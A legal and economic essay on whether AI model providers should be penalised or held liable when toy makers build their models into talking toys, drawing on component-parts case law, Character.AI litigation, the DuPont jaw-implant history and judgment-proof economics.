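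A provider could start by sending the toy maker the offending replies and a deadline for fixing the problem. For a toy that talks about sex, the deadline should be hours rather than weeks. Meanwhile, the provider could block anything a strict filter flags on that account, so that toys already in people's homes keep working. It could also cap the account's traffic at its current level, making it hard for the company to put thousands more toys into use before fixing the old ones. Or it could withdraw only the model that failed. In Kumma's case, OpenAI could have required FoloToy to stop using GPT-4o and test a newer model before offering it to children.

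A careless toy maker might treat such penalties as a cost of doing business, so they only work if the provider is willing to suspend the account when the toy fails again. The provider would also have to keep checking the toy, which costs more than closing an account.

A provider is more likely to use a small penalty than a large one, especially against a valuable customer. Landymore asked whether OpenAI would "pull the plug" on Mattel, its partner, if one of Mattel's toys ignored its guardrails. Cutting off Mattel would embarrass OpenAI and disappoint many children, so OpenAI would have strong reasons to find that the problem was not serious enough to justify suspension. It would have far less reason to avoid a smaller penalty, such as a stricter filter for two weeks. If suspension is the only penalty available, providers will probably impose it only on small toy makers.

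Providers could also publish notices about suspensions. For Kumma, OpenAI might have announced that it had suspended FoloToy on November 14 over sexually explicit replies from GPT-4o in the toy bear, and that the instructions for lighting matches came from another company's model. It might have added that it would restore access after an independent tester had held 500 long conversations without a similar failure. It would then publish the result in a second notice. Parents could check whether the problem still existed, and other providers could ask FoloToy about it before accepting the company as a customer.

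OpenAI already publishes such explanations when it bans people who use its models for propaganda. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published a blog post in August 2026 explaining why it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a think tank that OpenAI described as the core of a Russian influence operation. An earlier case study by OpenAI (2024) examined a post on X that appeared to expose a Russian troll account. OpenAI concluded that the post was a hoax and that its models could not have produced it, but that they had written earlier posts from the same account. Knowing which answers came from a provider's models would also help parents, because a toy bear's worst answers may come from two companies' models.

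Naming a toy company is riskier for OpenAI than naming a propagandist, because the company is a paying customer that may expect confidentiality and could sue if OpenAI got the facts wrong. A provider could reduce the risk by giving the toy maker a few days to respond and publishing its reply. Confidentiality was hardly an obstacle with FoloToy, since OpenAI had already confirmed the suspension to a consumer group by email.

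## What courts have held about suppliers of components

A suspension may stop a toy from repeating a dangerous answer, but the family of a child who has already acted on one would have to sue for damages. No American court appears to have decided whether a model provider is liable for harm caused by a toy's answers, so a judge would have to reason from cases about asbestos, batteries and an online chatbot.

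### The component-parts rule

Many American courts start with section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. It has no legal force until a court adopts it. The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), and courts in California, Florida and Texas also use it.

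Under section 5, a company that supplied a part for a dangerous product is liable only if the injured person proves one of two things. The first is that the part itself was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The second is that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the injury.

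The rule protects companies that can't know what their customers will build. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) that suppliers "cannot reasonably be expected to monitor the development of all potential products" that use their parts. Without the rule, a company that sells bolts to 10,000 customers would have to become an expert on ladders, prams and aircraft.

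Under the Restatement, a supplier need not warn anyone when a sophisticated buyer uses a part for a special purpose that the part doesn't suit. A model provider would probably argue that a toy bear for four-year-olds is such a purpose. A child's family would reply that many toy companies know little about language models, so they are not sophisticated buyers.

### If the model itself is defective

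Suppose again that a toy bear tells a six-year-old how to strike a match, and the child is badly burned. To win a claim that the model was defective, the family would have to prove that the model is legally a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the burn.

California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The Restatement rejects the consumer-expectations test, so the answer could differ from state to state. Under either test, the family would have a hard time winning over the match instructions, because an ordinary adult expects a general-purpose model to explain matches and the explanation is useful to adults.

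The provider might compare its model to a basic raw material such as sand, gravel or kerosene. According to the Restatement's drafters, such a material cannot have a defective design, and a manufacturer that puts it to a bad use is responsible for that decision. The comparison is imperfect because the provider does design its model, for instance when it decides in training what the model will refuse to discuss.

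The family would have a better argument about a bear that starts talking about sex after half an hour, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A safeguard that stops working looks much more like a defect than a correct answer given to the wrong person does. But American product liability law mainly compensates physical injuries, and a sexual conversation may not cause one, so the injury would be harder to claim for even though the defect is clearer.

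The family would also have to separate the model's contribution from the toy maker's, perhaps by having an expert test the same model with a more careful company's prompt and filter.

### If the provider helped build the toy

A family that cannot prove a defect in the model could try to prove that the provider took a substantial part in building the model into the bear. But the Tennessee court pointed to comment e of section 5, under which giving technical advice about a part is not enough by itself.

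Substantial participation can be hard to prove. In *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), a federal court in Florida found that designing seats together with the carmaker Saturn did not by itself make a car-seat maker a substantial participant. OpenAI did far less for FoloToy. It supplied an API key and public instructions, but it did not write the prompt or, as far as anyone knows, see the bear. On those facts, a family would almost certainly lose this argument.

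If an American court applied the same rule to Smart Hanhan, Huawei would be in a much weaker position because it helped design the toy. OpenAI's position in its partnership with Mattel is harder to judge without the contract, though Mattel's claim that it fully controls its products would help OpenAI in court.

This rule could discourage providers from helping toy makers. A provider whose engineers spend a month adjusting a toy bear's prompt comes closer to substantial participation than one that gives no help. However, a family suing the provider must also prove that the integration made the toy defective, so a provider that could document how its advice made the bear safer would have a good defense.

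### Leaving the warning to the buyer

Even a well-designed product can be legally defective if it lacks an adequate warning. *Webb* is the most useful case on whether a supplier may leave that warning to the company that buys its material.

During the 1970s, Special Electric brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, then the country's largest maker of asbestos products. Traces ended up in Johns-Manville's cement pipe. William Webb handled the pipe while working for a building supplier, and nobody warned him about the dust. In 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, reasoning that the company did not have to warn such an expert buyer.

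The Supreme Court of California disagreed and held that a supplier must prove two things to escape liability for a missing warning:

1. It adequately warned its buyer, or it sold to a sophisticated buyer that it knew was aware, or should have been aware, of the specific danger.
2. It actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on to the people who would use the product.

Special Electric had not proved that Johns-Manville knew the particular danger of crocidolite asbestos, or that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn others. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types. At least one of Special Electric's salespeople had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Nothing in the record suggested such reliance, and a former employee testified that Johns-Manville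 had failed to warn even its own workers.

A provider's standard terms might not satisfy the court's first requirement. A toy maker could read SpaceXSI's general warning about offensive output and still not know that a model's safeguards may fail in a long conversation. Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos was not enough, so a toy company's general knowledge that chatbots make mistakes should not be enough either. OpenAI's public statement about long conversations was more specific, but OpenAI would have to show that the statement had reached the toy maker or that any competent toy maker should have known about it.

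To decide whether a supplier's reliance was reasonable, courts consider how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on a warning, and whether the supplier could have warned users itself. The California court noted that a supplier of something extremely dangerous may have to ask about its buyer's warning practices. It also recognized that a manufacturer may keep quiet if a warning would make its product less attractive. A company that advertises a toy as "a safe, gentle friend" has this reason not to warn buyers that the toy may discuss bondage.

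But the court also said that the buyer usually has its own legal duty to warn. A supplier may generally assume that the buyer will obey the law, unless the supplier knows facts that suggest a substantial risk that the buyer won't. A provider could therefore have relied on an unknown toy maker to give warnings in 2024 more easily than on FoloToy after PIRG's report.

A model provider can't mail a warning to families whose names it doesn't have, but it could require its customers to print one. In a partly dissenting opinion, Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye suggested that information technology may now let suppliers find out how buyers use their materials and reach the people at risk. She also argued that a supplier should never be allowed to assume that its buyer knows the danger, because warning a direct customer costs so little. A model provider already emails its customers about billing,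 so it could send them warnings the same way.

Two older California cases that the court discussed would help providers more. In *Persons v. Salomon* (1990), a ski-binding maker had told a rental shop which boots did not work with its bindings and how to treat them. The maker did not also have to warn each skier. A provider could likewise tell toy makers to test conversations longer than half an hour and to filter every reply.

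In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), the court held that a company that supplied silicone for breast implants had no duty to warn patients, even though it knew how its material was used. Congress protected suppliers of implant materials by statute the same year, in the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The *Artiglio* court set four conditions for relieving a supplier of this duty: the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer substantially changes it during manufacturing, and the supplier has only a limited role in the finished product. A model provider would struggle to show substantial change. A toy maker's prompt influences the model's reply, but a toy without a filter reads that reply aloud unchanged.

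These cases all concern warnings, which protect children only if a parent reads and follows them. The jury in *Webb* rejected the separate claim that the asbestos was defectively designed.

### When a toy needs somebody else's part

A toy maker might argue that it made only a plush bear with a speaker and that another company supplied the dangerous part. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019).

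Five companies made pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos to work as intended, but the companies delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans who had served on the ships developed cancer. Their families could not recover much from the bankrupt asbestos manufacturers and apparently believed the Navy was immune, so they sued the equipment makers for failing to warn.

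The court held, six to three, that a manufacturer must warn when its product requires a part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the part is likely to make the combined product dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer has no reason to think users will realize the danger. The court rejected a broader rule that would have required warnings about every part a customer might foreseeably add. It sent the cases back without deciding whether the companies had breached the duty.

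An AI toy fits the three conditions well. Without a language model, Kumma is an ordinary stuffed bear. After PIRG published its findings, FoloToy could hardly deny knowing that models can produce unsuitable answers, and parents may not expect a toy sold in a shop to discuss sex. The reasoning could apply even when the owner picks the model from a menu, because the toy still needs a model to talk.

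The decision supports the view that the toy maker should be held responsible. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a product's manufacturer will often be better placed to warn than the company that made a part, which may know only that the part has many possible uses. OpenAI is in the part maker's position when an anonymous developer opens an account, but no longer is once the developer uses the system prompt to instruct the model to speak like a friend to a five-year-old.

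The court limited its holding to maritime law, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors. State courts may follow the reasoning in a toy case but don't have to. They may also reach different conclusions about suppliers, whose duties *DeVries* did not decide. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* contrasts the decision with section 5, under which a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own part.

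### Batteries that were not for consumers

Lawsuits over exploding batteries are the closest parallel to the complaint that model providers sell something unsuitable for children and then ignore how it is used. Manufacturers such as LG Chem and Samsung SDI sell lithium-ion cells known as 18650s to companies that seal them into packs for laptops and power tools. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), other people separate the cells, rewrap them and sell them loose to consumers. Some consumers put them in e-cigarettes or carry spares in a pocket, where the exposed terminals can short-circuit.

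LG Chem's *Li-ion Battery Safety Guide* warns that the company has not approved its cells for sale to individuals for vaping. In *LG Chem v. Wilson*, one of several such cases before the Texas Court of Appeals, LG Chem's representative said the company makes the cells for "sophisticated companies." LG Chem's position closely resembles Google's ban on children's products that use the Gemini API.

Most of the rulings concern personal jurisdiction, a court's power to make a company from another state or country defend itself there. A ruling that LG Chem must face a lawsuit in Texas does not decide whether its battery was defective.

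| Case | What the court decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LG Chem v. Morgan*, Texas Supreme Court, 2023 | Jurisdiction | LG Chem must face the lawsuit in Texas |
| Jeffrey Huntington's lawsuit, federal district court, 2023 | Jurisdiction | Claim against LG Chem fails |
| *Peters v. Samsung SDI*, Minnesota Court of Appeals, 2025 | Jurisdiction | Samsung must face the lawsuit in Minnesota |
| *Ethridge v. Samsung SDI*, federal appeals court, 2025 | Jurisdiction | Samsung does not have to face the lawsuit in Texas |
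| Lawsuit against LG Chem America, Georgia trial court, 2025 | Whether a jury should consider fault | The case can go to a jury |
| *Brewer v. Samsung Electronics America*, Georgia, 2020 to 2026 | Neither; the company did not respond in time | $10.8 million judgment by default |

In *Morgan*, LG Chem argued that it had aimed its battery cells at industrial customers in Texas, not at people who vape. *Texas Supreme Court Affirms Specific Personal Jurisdiction over Non-resident Battery Manufacturer* (Esposito, 2023) explains that the court found this distinction irrelevant to jurisdiction. LG Chem had sold thousands of the cells in Texas, and jurisdiction did not require it to have intended the use that injured the plaintiff. A Chinese model company that sells API access to American businesses might similarly have to defend itself in an American state, even if its terms forbid use in toys.

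*Ethridge v. Samsung SDI Company, Limited* is more interesting for model providers because the battery maker had checked its customers. James Ethridge bought a Samsung cell on Amazon, and it exploded in his pocket. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit first ruled that Texas had jurisdiction, then reversed itself in December 2025 after finding an overlooked paragraph in the record. The paragraph described how Samsung requires buyers to apply for its cells and rejects anyone with ties to the e-cigarette industry. The court affirmed the dismissal of Ethridge's claim because Samsung had structured its sales to keep loose cells away from consumers. It did not decide whether a company needs such strict checks to avoid jurisdiction.

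This gives a foreign provider a reason to ask its customers whether they make toys, whereas COPPA can discourage asking. Asking helps OpenAI less, because a family can sue the company in its home state of California regardless of what it asks at sign-up.

Samsung is also in a better position than an AI provider that bans use in toys but doesn't check whether customers comply. Samsung rejected risky buyers, and Ethridge's battery came from a seller it had not authorized. By contrast, a toy maker that breaks Google's ban may be Google's own customer, and Google can read the requests it sends.

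The conflict between the courts remains. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court denied both Ethridge's petition and Samsung's petition in the Minnesota case, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies 2 Petitions In Exploding Vape Cases Against Battery Makers* (2026).

The law on fault is much less settled. *LG Unit Must Face Ga. Jury Over Exploding Battery Claims* (Riggall, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit because LG Chem America may not have done enough to prevent people from misusing its batteries for vaping. If other courts accept that reasoning, a supplier may have to do more than print a warning. That would help a family suing an AI provider that asked the toy maker no questions, but the judge decided only that a jury could consider whether LG Chem America had done enough.

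The $10.8 million judgment against Samsung is much less useful than its size suggests, because the judge found Samsung liable without a trial on fault after it failed to respond to the complaint (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Samsung can't void $10M judgment in exploding battery case*, 2025). Georgia's Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026, according to Samsung Electronics America's (2026) petition to the U.S. Supreme Court.

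Lawsuits can also reveal what a supplier knew. The *Petite v LG Chem Complaint* (2023) alleges that an LG witness admitted in testimony that the company makes batteries intended for e-cigarettes, which would contradict its public position. In a toy case, lawyers would ask for a provider's internal messages about customers with names like "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

### My Friend Cayla and its speech supplier

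Campaigners tried to hold an AI supplier responsible for a talking toy a decade before the current dispute. In December 2016, four American groups, including the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (now Fairplay), complained to the FTC about My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions over the internet. The complaint named the doll's maker, Genesis Toys, and Nuance Communications, whose speech recognition service received the children's recordings.

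The groups alleged that both companies had broken COPPA by collecting the recordings without proper parental consent. They also objected that Nuance could use children's voices to improve products it sold to other customers, including military and intelligence agencies. Nuance replied that it did not share one customer's recordings with another.

The FTC never announced a case against either company. German regulators banned the doll in February 2017 as a concealed surveillance device and told parents to destroy it, but did not penalize Nuance. The complaint therefore produced no ruling on suppliers. It also concerned what Nuance did with the recordings, which Nuance controlled, while Kumma's answers came from one company's model following another company's instructions.

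### Google and Character.AI

The closest court decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier built the language model LaMDA.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Google asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court let two theories against Google go ahead. At that stage, the judge had to accept Garcia's allegations as true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

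One of Garcia's theories was that Google had supplied a component. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, whose underlying model began at Google, and that the app could not have existed without the specialized chips Google provided through its cloud service. The judge found that this much involvement could count as substantial participation, and that the model's humanlike manner could be the defect that led to Sewell's death.

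The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, so a company that merely ignored warning signs is not liable. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. The judge also found that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, whereas Twitter, in an earlier Supreme Court case, had offered a terrorist group the same service as everyone else.

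A standard API account looks more like Twitter's service than Google's. FoloToy apparently got the same access to GPT-4o as any other paying developer, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI knew what the bear was saying before PIRG did. A provider would face more legal risk if it kept serving a toy maker after seeing transcripts of sexual conversations with children, or if it built a special model for a large toy company.

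Google said it strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied having created any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer called the ruling historic. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman criticizes it because he thinks the combination of the tragic facts and the novelty of generative AI "flummoxes the judge." Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

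In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement ended the case before a jury could decide whether Google had supplied anything defective.

### Is a model a product?

American law applies strict liability to defective products. A toy bear is clearly a product, but it is less certain whether a model running on a remote server is one, especially when the complaint is about the words it produces.

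American courts generally don't treat ideas or information as products. The *Garcia* judge cited decisions rejecting product liability claims over the contents of video games and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. A provider could argue that directions for striking a match are also information, whether they come from a book or a toy bear.

Courts have sometimes separated an app's design from the messages it carries. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a lawsuit alleging that Lyft's app had distracted a driver who then hit someone, a Florida court held that the app was a product. The judge in *Garcia* applied the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or of a way to exclude indecent content, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the app. The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is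 speech protected by the First Amendment.

A family's lawyer would therefore base a claim against the model's supplier on the model's design, for example by alleging that the company sold a model whose safeguards stop working in long conversations. If the lawyer instead alleged that the model told a child how to light a match, the company could reply that information is not a product. A claim about a missing filter is also about design, but the toy maker is the more natural defendant for it.

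Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as part of a wider trend in which courts extend this focus on design from social media to AI chatbots. Product Law Perspective reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young plaintiff who had sued two social media platforms over their "addictive" design. The verdict rested on negligence, which avoids some of the argument over what counts as a product. The platforms had designed the services the plaintiff used, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a company that supplied a model to someone else.

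### A bolt and a hosted model

Courts excuse component suppliers because they can't track how their parts are used in thousands of products. A bolt maker, for example, has no control over a bolt once it leaves the factory. Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to a provider that hosts its own model, because the provider keeps control of the model and may receive a prompt that describes the product and the child. In *Garcia*, the judge found that the defendants could owe a duty of care under Florida law partly because they were in a position to control the risk.

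A hosted model can also become more dangerous after a family buys the toy. Suppose a toy maker runs 1,000 test conversations in September without a serious failure. The provider updates the model in November without changing its name, and in December the toy explains to a child how to light a match. The toy maker has not changed its prompt or filter. The family would have a strong argument that the provider's update caused any resulting injury, and the toy maker's test records would support it. The EU's Product Liability Directive expressly covers such updates, while an American court would have to decide how to apply rules developed for physical components.

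Yet the same continuing control helps the provider argue that it offers a service rather than a product. A family suing over a service would normally have to prove carelessness, which is harder than proving a defect. The toy maker has continuing control too. A provider that could read a conversation may not have read it. If courts treated the ability to monitor as knowledge, providers would have a reason to sell more services that keep no records.

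I think the provider's control should matter more in a negligence case than in a product defect case. A jury deciding negligence can ask what a reasonable company would have done with the information it had, and the answer may be very different for a new account than for one PIRG has complained about twice.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, because its developer has no more control over a downloaded copy than a manufacturer has over a bolt it has sold. The *Garcia* judge noted that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. The developer of an open-weight model might try to extend that point, but a toy maker that downloads Llama is using the model itself, not just similar technology. A family's lawyer would therefore have to find out how the toy maker got its model before deciding whom to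 sue.

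## Which arrangement would make toys safer

Economists who study accident law compare rules by how much harm each would prevent for the money companies spend on prevention, whereas courts decide who pays after a particular child is hurt.

The best-known answer comes from the law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a test for courts. Under an older formula from Judge Learned Hand, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. Hirschoff and Calabresi would have the court ask only who was in the best position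 to make that comparison and act on it. Their test suits AI toys because a toy maker can find out how many bad answers a month of test conversations would catch, which judges don't know.

The cheapest avoider depends on the harm. For directions on lighting a match, it is probably the toy maker, which can filter them out. But suppose 500 toy makers use a model whose safeguards weaken in long conversations. The provider is the cheapest avoider if it can fix the model for $5 million, or $10,000 per toy maker, while each toy maker would have to spend $50,000 on a filter to get the same result.

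### A toy maker with little to lose

Putting the cost of an accident on the company that can prevent it most cheaply works only if that company can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) analyzed companies and people who can't. He explains that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

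A hypothetical toy line has a 10% chance of causing $20 million in harm, for example by starting a fire in an apartment building. Testing costs $300,000 and cuts the chance to 2%, which reduces the expected harm from $2 million to $400,000. That $1.6 million reduction is more than the cost of testing, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would test.

The toy maker has only $1 million in assets. Testing would cut its expected payments from $100,000 to $20,000, but that $80,000 saving is less than the cost of testing, so it doesn't test. It would need about $3.75 million in assets for testing to pay for itself.

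A negligence rule helps slightly. Shavell points out that a careful company avoids all liability under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes it less likely to have to pay. If courts accept the tests as reasonable care, testing saves this toy maker $100,000 instead of $80,000. That is still too little to justify testing, although a company with $3 million would now have enough to lose to make testing worthwhile.

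A company with few assets may also sell a product that should not be on the market. Suppose the product earns a profit of $1 million before testing and accidents. It is worth selling if the maker tests it, because the tests and the remaining expected harm total $700,000. Without tests, the expected harm is $2 million, which exceeds the profit. The maker sells it untested anyway, because its own expected payments for that harm are only $100,000.

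### Insurance, or a shop that asks for proof

Suppose the law requires the toy maker to insure against the full $20 million. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $2 million for an untested line and $400,000 for a tested one. If the insurer can check whether the line was tested, the toy maker saves $1.6 million in premiums by spending $300,000 on testing. It will either test or drop the line, since a $2 million premium is twice its profit.

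Requiring insurance can make toys less safe if the insurer can't check what the toy maker does to prevent accidents. The maker then pays the same premium whether or not it tests its toys, and the insurer pays for any accident, so the maker has no financial reason to test. Shavell expects insurers to have more trouble monitoring a company's behavior than verifying that it has installed a safety device. A test report is easy to check, but the policy would have to require a new one after each change to the prompt or model.

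Few toy makers this small would buy the insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses they could never pay anyway. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that making insurance compulsory can exclude companies that can't afford the premium, even when their products would do more good than harm. In this example, a toy maker needs $700,000 for tests and insurance before it sells anything, so a startup with $200,000 would have to borrow the rest.

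Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring less coverage. With $5 million of coverage, testing would still be worthwhile because it cuts the premium from $500,000 to $100,000. But victims of a $20 million accident could then recover less than $6 million.

Shavell also gives a reason not to require insurance when a company's victims are its own customers. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, which already gives the company a reason to make it safer. This argument is weak for AI toys, because parents can rarely judge the danger before they buy.

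Retailers can get the toy maker to test without help from courts or insurers. Suppose testing costs $300,000, and shops that bring in 60% of the line's $1 million profit refuse to stock it without a test report. The toy maker would lose $600,000 by not testing, so it tests, even if it is based abroad and no family could collect from it. If those shops bring in only 20% of the profit, the maker would lose just $200,000 by not testing, so it doesn't test. Amazon's pre-approval rule could therefore have a large effect if Amazon asks for the right tests.

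Even if tests are required, families still bear some of the harm. A tested toy line carries $400,000 of expected harm, and a toy maker with $1 million can be expected to pay only $20,000 of it. Shavell points out that under safety regulation in general, a company that only has to follow the rules doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway.

### When a liable provider refuses every toy maker

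The law could also make the model provider share liability. Shavell finds that extending liability to a second company reduces risk if that company has assets and can control what the first does. A provider can refuse to issue an API key until it sees a test report. The toy maker then has to test the toy, because it can't sell a talking toy without a model.

But the provider can refuse to supply toy makers at all. Suppose it earns $60,000 from this toy maker over the life of the toy line.

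| Provider's share of a $20 million accident | Expected cost if the toy is untested | Expected cost if the toy is tested | Whom the provider supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | Any toy maker |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | Only toy makers that test |
| $19 million (everything the toy maker can't pay) | $1.9 million | $380,000 | No toy makers at its usual price |

A share between $600,000 and $3 million gives the provider a reason to insist on tests and still lets it make a profit, so the toys get tested. Full liability may lead to no toys being made. Shavell reports a similar result from research on lenders. When they can't observe how careful their borrowers are, it may be best to make the lenders only partly liable for the harm their borrowers cause.

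A provider liable for $19 million could still supply the maker of a tested toy by charging an extra $320,000, which this toy maker could afford. But the provider would need to know which toy makers have tested. If half of them have and it can't tell which, its average expected cost is $1.14 million per toy maker, more than the entire profit from a toy line. Toy makers couldn't afford a price that covered the risk, so the provider would refuse them all, including those that had tested.

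Legal fees alone could have the same effect. If a provider wins every lawsuit but spends $4 million on lawyers after each accident, even a tested toy costs the provider an expected $80,000 in fees, more than the $60,000 the provider earns from it.

### DuPont and the jaw implants

The chemical company DuPont faced this problem with Teflon, its nonstick plastic. Judge Bowman (1996) recounts the history in a federal appeals court decision, *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation*. In 1967 DuPont learned that Charles Homsy, a researcher at a Houston hospital, planned to use Teflon in implants. DuPont warned the hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use and that, according to published reports, Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. It supplied the material after the hospital signed a disclaimer. Homsy founded the company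 Vitek in 1969, and in 1977 DuPont had him sign a similar statement.

Vitek's jaw implants sold for at least $50 each and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized their sale in 1983. By the late 1980s the Teflon film was clearly breaking into particles, and patients complained of pain and damaged bone. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989 because it was concerned about lawsuits, and the FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont.

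In *Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours*, the appeals court had about 280 of these cases before it and ruled for DuPont. Bowman reasoned that Teflon was safe for many uses and that the mistake was Vitek's decision to put it in a jaw. Judge Heaney dissented, objecting to protection for suppliers that know both how a customer will use their product and that the use is dangerous. His argument should worry a model provider more if it has read the toy's system prompt.

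The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) reports that over ten years DuPont faced 651 lawsuits in 41 states over less than $100 worth of Teflon, and spent several million dollars successfully defending itself. These figures come from DuPont's own lawyer. Many other suppliers also stopped selling to implant makers. They gave up very little business, since permanent implants used only about 0.002% as much polyester yarn as other markets did.

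Five members of the committee dissented and denied any shortage of implants. They cited U.S. PIRG, the consumer group whose education fund now tests AI toys. It had found that a register of medical devices still listed several manufacturers for almost every permanent implant in supposedly short supply. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how much raw material the manufacturers had left. The dissenters also suggested that implant makers could indemnify their suppliers or add them to their insurance policies. Insurance was the better suggestion, because an indemnity from Vitek would have been worth little after it went bankrupt.

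### What the 1998 Act protects

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 to keep implant materials available. In *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) noted that no supplier had ever been liable, but that suppliers feared defending themselves in court would cost far more than they could earn.

Under the Act, a company that supplies a part or raw material for an implant is normally not liable for harm the implant causes. It can ask a judge to dismiss the case early, usually before the patient's lawyers can demand its internal documents. The U.S. Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers* lists exceptions for a supplier that also made or sold the implant, or whose material caused the harm because it didn't meet the contract or specifications. Patients harmed by silicone gel in breast implants can still sue suppliers under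 the ordinary rules.

Congress also let patients ask to bring a supplier back into a case after a final judgment against the manufacturer. The supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing must have caused the harm, and the other defendants must be unlikely to pay in full. This directly addresses the judgment-proof problem, but patients who settle may lose their claim against the supplier. In a case over a broken artificial hip, Jeffrey Connell and his wife settled with the implant's manufacturer (Midpage's *Jeffrey Connell v. Lima Corporate*). A federal appeals court then held that the company that had made the hip's stem was immune and that the couple could not bring it back into the case (Justia's *Connell v. Lima Corporate* (2021)).

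The Act seems to have had a limited effect. Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply about a year later. Rogers, Fornadel and Crolley (2021), in *Connell v. Lima Corporate and the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, write that the Act has played a minor role in lawsuits over medical devices. This history is therefore stronger evidence that lawsuits can drive suppliers away than that legal protection brings them back.

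### A heart valve and a talking bear

Model providers could leave the toy market as easily as DuPont left Vitek, because toys are probably a tiny part of their business. But much less would be lost, since some patients would die without a heart valve, while a child can still play with a bear that has lost its AI model. Toy makers could also go back to prewritten lines, which Mattel used for Hello Barbie. Campaigners who want AI toys off the market would consider it a success if every provider refused to supply toy makers.

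When Congress protected implant suppliers, it could also point to the federal law that requires device manufacturers to show that their products are safe and effective. That safeguard failed with Vitek, but American toy makers don't have to show anything comparable about what an AI toy says. Giving model providers the same protection would remove one reason for caution without adding another.

A better law for toys would make the provider's protection conditional. A provider could get an early dismissal if it had asked whether the customer made toys, had required tests and had acted on complaints. A court could bring the provider back into the case, even after the family had settled, if the provider's own negligence had contributed to the harm and the toy maker couldn't pay. This would reduce legal costs for careful providers while keeping careless ones at risk of liability. A signed promise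 from the toy maker should not be enough, since DuPont collected signatures in 1967 and 1977 and Vitek's implants still injured patients.

### Where the toy makers would go

Congress found in 1998 that foreign suppliers were also refusing to sell materials for certain American implants. Toy makers have far more choice of suppliers, as FoloToy's reported move to Coze suggests, so if an AI provider refuses to serve them, they may switch to a worse model.

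Suppose 100 toy makers use a careful provider's model, and each has a 10% chance of a serious accident. Switching to a less careful provider raises that chance to 15%. If the careful provider stops serving toy makers and 50 of them switch while the rest give up, the expected number of accidents falls from 10 to 7.5. If 80 switch, it rises to 12. The refusal makes children safer only if fewer than two-thirds of the toy makers switch.

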